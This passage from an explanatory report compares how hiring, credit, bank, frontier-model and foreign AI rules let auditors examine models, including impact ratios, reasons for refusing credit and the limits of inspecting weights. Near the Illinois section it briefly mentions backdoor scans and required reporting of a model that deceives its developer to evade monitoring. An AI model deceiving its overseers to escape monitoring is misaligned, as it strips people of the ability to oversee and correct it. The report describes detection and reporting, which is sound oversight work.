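This objection has less force against access. An authority can benefit from trying a method without trusting it, as long as it treats the result as a lead and tests it. But Goyal and colleagues' fairness experiment suggests that access should not come first, since additional queries generally helped more than internal data. For a credit-scoring system, an authority could probably learn more about accuracy and unequal treatment from a complete set of applications, scores and repayments than from the weights, and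 Article 74 already entitles it to the datasets used in development. It most clearly lacks an explicit power to access the trained model when those records and tests of the running system leave a specific suspicion unresolved.

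## What rules in the United States and elsewhere require

The United States has no general law like the EU AI Act. Instead, New York City's rules on hiring tools require selection rates, nationwide rules on credit require reasons for a decision, and a few states' rules on the most powerful AI models require documents about the developer's safety process. None of these rules requires a mechanistic explanation of a model.

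### Selection rates in New York City

If employers in New York City used the applicant-ranking product, they would come under Local Law 144. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool there unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation for tools that select applicants:

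```
selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio   = selection rate of a category
                 / selection rate of the most selected category
```

The auditor has to calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These figures come from the city's own worked example, in which none of the people shown is Hispanic:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
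|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

For Black men, the ratio is 95/226 divided by 215/412, or 0.806. An auditor who looked only at sex would have missed this gap, because the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979. Ratios for small categories are unreliable. If the employer had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio for that category would have risen from 0.789 to 0.902. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish its numbers.

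Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The federal guidelines on which its calculation is based generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law once it has had the audit done, published the result and notified candidates.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This method can miss a large difference among the highest scores. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, it interviews no women.

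An auditor cannot get any of these figures from embeddings or weights. The applicant database holds a vector for each CV, but the vector does not record whether the employer selected the person. A probe could estimate each applicant's sex, but the rule requires the auditor to report how many people's category is unknown, and replacing the unknowns with estimates would hide that number.

An auditor can't calculate the impact ratio from the weights alone either, even with a complete understanding of them. Network C, the small hiring network that rejects people with long career breaks, accepted 40% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.44. In another city, where only 20% of women and 10% of men have had long breaks, the same network with the same weights accepts 80% of women and 90% of men, a ratio of 0.89.

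The audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool, so an auditor with good records can complete it without running the model or opening its files. Employers can pool their data, but an employer that has used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributes its own data. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from.

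The rule doesn't give the auditor a right to inspect the model. In the city's examples, the employer or the vendor supplies the data, so the auditor depends on them for complete records. Whether the law applies also depends on how the employer uses the tool, which the files don't record, so one employer might need an audit while another using the same checkpoint doesn't. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

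### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, each applicant who is refused credit is entitled to specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, "length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether their residence was too short.

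Some reasons that lenders give applicants are too vague to satisfy the regulation. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's statement that it is insufficient to tell applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender also can't choose the closest reason on a standard form if it didn't use that factor. According to the copy of the regulation's Appendix C at CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

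The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the averages below are for applicants who only just passed under the invented scoring rule a bank used to reject Jonas Weber.

| Factor | Weber's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
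| Missed payments | −10 | −3 | 7 |
| Years in current job | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Under one method, missed payments come first among the reasons for refusing Weber. The other method compares him with all applicants. If they average −9 points for missed payments and 18 for years in the job, he falls short by 1 point and 10 points, so years in the job comes first. A lender that scores 20 factors could therefore send different lists of four reasons for the same refusal, depending on the method. An auditor whose list differs from the lender's has not shown that the notice is wrong.

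Neither calculation requires knowledge of hidden units, but both depend on each factor having its own points, which may not be true of a neural network. Suppose a network subtracts 20 points only when an applicant has both a missed payment and less than five years in the job. Fixing either problem would restore all 20 points, so there is no reason to assign more of them to one factor than to the other. The commentary allows other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it doesn't explain how to divide the 20 points.

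An auditor can sometimes detect a false reason from the weights. If a notice gives "length of residence" as a reason, but the stored network has no input for residence or every weight attached to that input is zero, the network did not use it. To check this, the auditor would need a list of what each input means. The reason might still be true for another part of the process. When a loan officer rejects someone who passed the automated stage, the commentary requires reasons from the officer's review, which the weights do not record.

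If a lender turned each application letter into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and scored that vector, it could not truthfully name a factor from the stored numbers alone. "Component 412 was too low" would mean nothing to an applicant. The lender would have to find out which part of the letter affected the score, most likely by editing the letter and rerunning both the embedding model and the scoring model.

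*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) applied the requirement for specific reasons to complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that use AI and pick reasons from a sample form even when those reasons do not fit. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the requirement remains. As of August 2026, the commentary still required lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, as it had before the circulars.

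More importantly, Regulation B has expressly excluded the "effects test" since 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Under that test, a neutral lending rule could be discriminatory because of its unequal results. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

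If the change stands, federal credit cases will depend less on gaps in approval rates and more on evidence that a lender treated people differently because of a protected trait. A formal verifier can supply some of this evidence from a model's weights. It could not show why a company chose to penalise career breaks, as network C does. Evidence of the company's reasons would have to come from its emails and design documents.

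### Checking models at banks

On 17 April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance for banks on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides model checking into an assessment of the model's design (conceptual soundness) and a comparison of its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis). Banks should also keep monitoring a model after they start using it.

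The guidance mentions interpretability only as an option. It says that evaluating the theory behind some models may be impractical, and gives "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. A bank could therefore study a network's weights or just compare the network's predictions with those of a simpler model.

Static inspection could help assess a credit scorer's conceptual soundness, for example by proving that an extra missed payment never raises the score. Outcomes analysis needs repayment records. Banks that buy a model may not receive its code, data or method, but under the guidance they should still understand its design and check its performance. If a vendor supplied only a checkpoint, the bank would have little information for doing either.

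The guidance has little legal force. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and AI agents from it. It therefore covers a conventional neural network that scores loans but not a language model that reads loan applications and writes recommendations. The agencies announced in the bulletin that they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

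### Published safety plans in California and New York

State laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models, concern the developer's process. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports among the common duties under such laws.

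A developer can meet these duties without explaining how its model works internally. Outsiders also have little way to check the documents. The law firm Akerman says that neither state has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. If a developer reported that it had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons, a reader could not tell from the model's weights whether the test took place.

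California has since begun to regulate the people who might do such checks. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns "independent verification organizations", or auditors designated by the state. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for designation. Applicants will have to describe their expertise and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they plan to use.

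SB 813 leaves room for an auditor who specialises in reading weights, although it does not mention weights or interpretability. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks from a system or model "in operation". An auditor who proposed to run neither would have to explain how to assess those risks from a stored file.

SB 813 does not require companies to undergo audits, and it gives auditors no right of access, so a designated auditor gets only what the client agrees to provide. A developer may still want an audit because it could be evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The fact that the audit followed an identified standard is relevant in such a case but not conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

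### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. It is the only US law on frontier models that requires third-party audits. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only US AI law of any kind to do so, but New York City already required independent bias audits of hiring tools.

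The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company that ranks job applicants would not qualify, though the developer of a language model it uses might.

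The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. Its report must cover:

- any material departures from the requirements, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

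None of this requires the auditor to judge independently whether the model is safe. If a developer's framework promises only a weak test for cyber capabilities, and the developer runs that test and publishes the result, the auditor may find that it complied. Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves the public to judge them. However, the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that described the weak test as a strong one would risk violating it.

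The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. These materials could include model weights, but the Act does not list them. It mentions weights mainly as something to protect. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, and the theft of weights can lead to a reportable incident if someone is hurt. The sections on developers' duties do not mention interpretability.

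Whether an auditor needs the weights therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer's framework commits it to scanning every model for backdoors before release, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the scan results, and perhaps to repeat the scan on the stored file. If the framework relies only on behavioural tests, the developer could argue that the test records are enough. The Act has no procedure for settling disagreements about what is reasonably necessary.

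The developer may also require the auditor to review materials on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. An auditor could still calculate a checkpoint's cryptographic hash there and compare it with the hash recorded when the developer ran its safety tests. A match would help verify the developer's paperwork.

Developers must also report certain incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model, outside of testing, deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Probes on activations might help a developer detect such deception, but the Act does not prescribe a method. A developer that skips its audit or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

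Federal law could eventually take over part of this role. DLA Piper describes the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft by two members of Congress under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large frontier developers. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply by following a designated federal law if that law requires substantially equivalent audits.

### Explanations in South Korea and tests in China

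South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law in force since 22 January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used for hiring and loan screening. Under Article 34, a business that provides such a system must have a plan for explaining, as far as technically possible, the final result, the main criteria behind it, and an overview of the training data.

This requirement is broader than the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit, since a US lender does not have to describe its training data. An auditor might recover the main criteria from the weights of a very small network with labelled inputs, but the overview of the training data would have to come from the developer's records. The words "technically possible" also give a business some room to argue that it cannot explain a large network in detail, although listing the main criteria does not require tracing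 a result through every layer.

China's rules rely more on tests before release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Technical requirements from China's cybersecurity standards committee (2024) set minimums for the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. An auditor cannot measure either rate without running the model or having a trustworthy record of its answers.

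The same requirements cover training data. Reviewers must manually check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An auditor needs the data itself for this check, because they cannot recover a random sample of training documents from the model's weights.

Article 19 of the Interim Measures relates more closely to a model's internals. During an inspection, the authorities can require a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and the "mechanism" of its algorithm, and to give technical support. The article does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so a general description of the architecture and training might be enough, or an inspector might ask for more. A provider with only a checkpoint could describe the architecture but not the labelling rules.

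### The rules compared

The last column of the table applies when the auditor has genuine files and knows what the inputs mean. "Access" means what the rule itself provides, though a company may voluntarily give an auditor more.

| Rule | Object examined | Form of evidence | Access | Could static inspection satisfy any part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selections or scores by category | Counts, rates and impact ratios | Data from employers or vendors; no right to the model | No |
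| US credit rules, Regulation B | One refusal | Principal reasons | The applicant receives reasons, not the model | Only for a very small scoring network; it can also expose some false reasons |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | A bank's model and its use | Design review, outcomes analysis, monitoring | No new right; vendors may withhold code and data | Part of the design review |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The developer's safety process | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | No mandatory outside auditor | No |
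| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors themselves | Qualifications, methods, independence | No right to a client's model | No, though an auditor could propose it as a method |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act's framework section | Annual audit report | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | File identity, or a weight scan the framework promises |
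| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Results of high-impact AI | Result, main criteria, overview of training data | Explanation, as far as technically possible | Main criteria of a very small network |
| China, generative AI rules | Answers, training data and the filed algorithm | Test results, data samples, filings | Explanations and technical support for inspectors | Part of a description of the algorithm |
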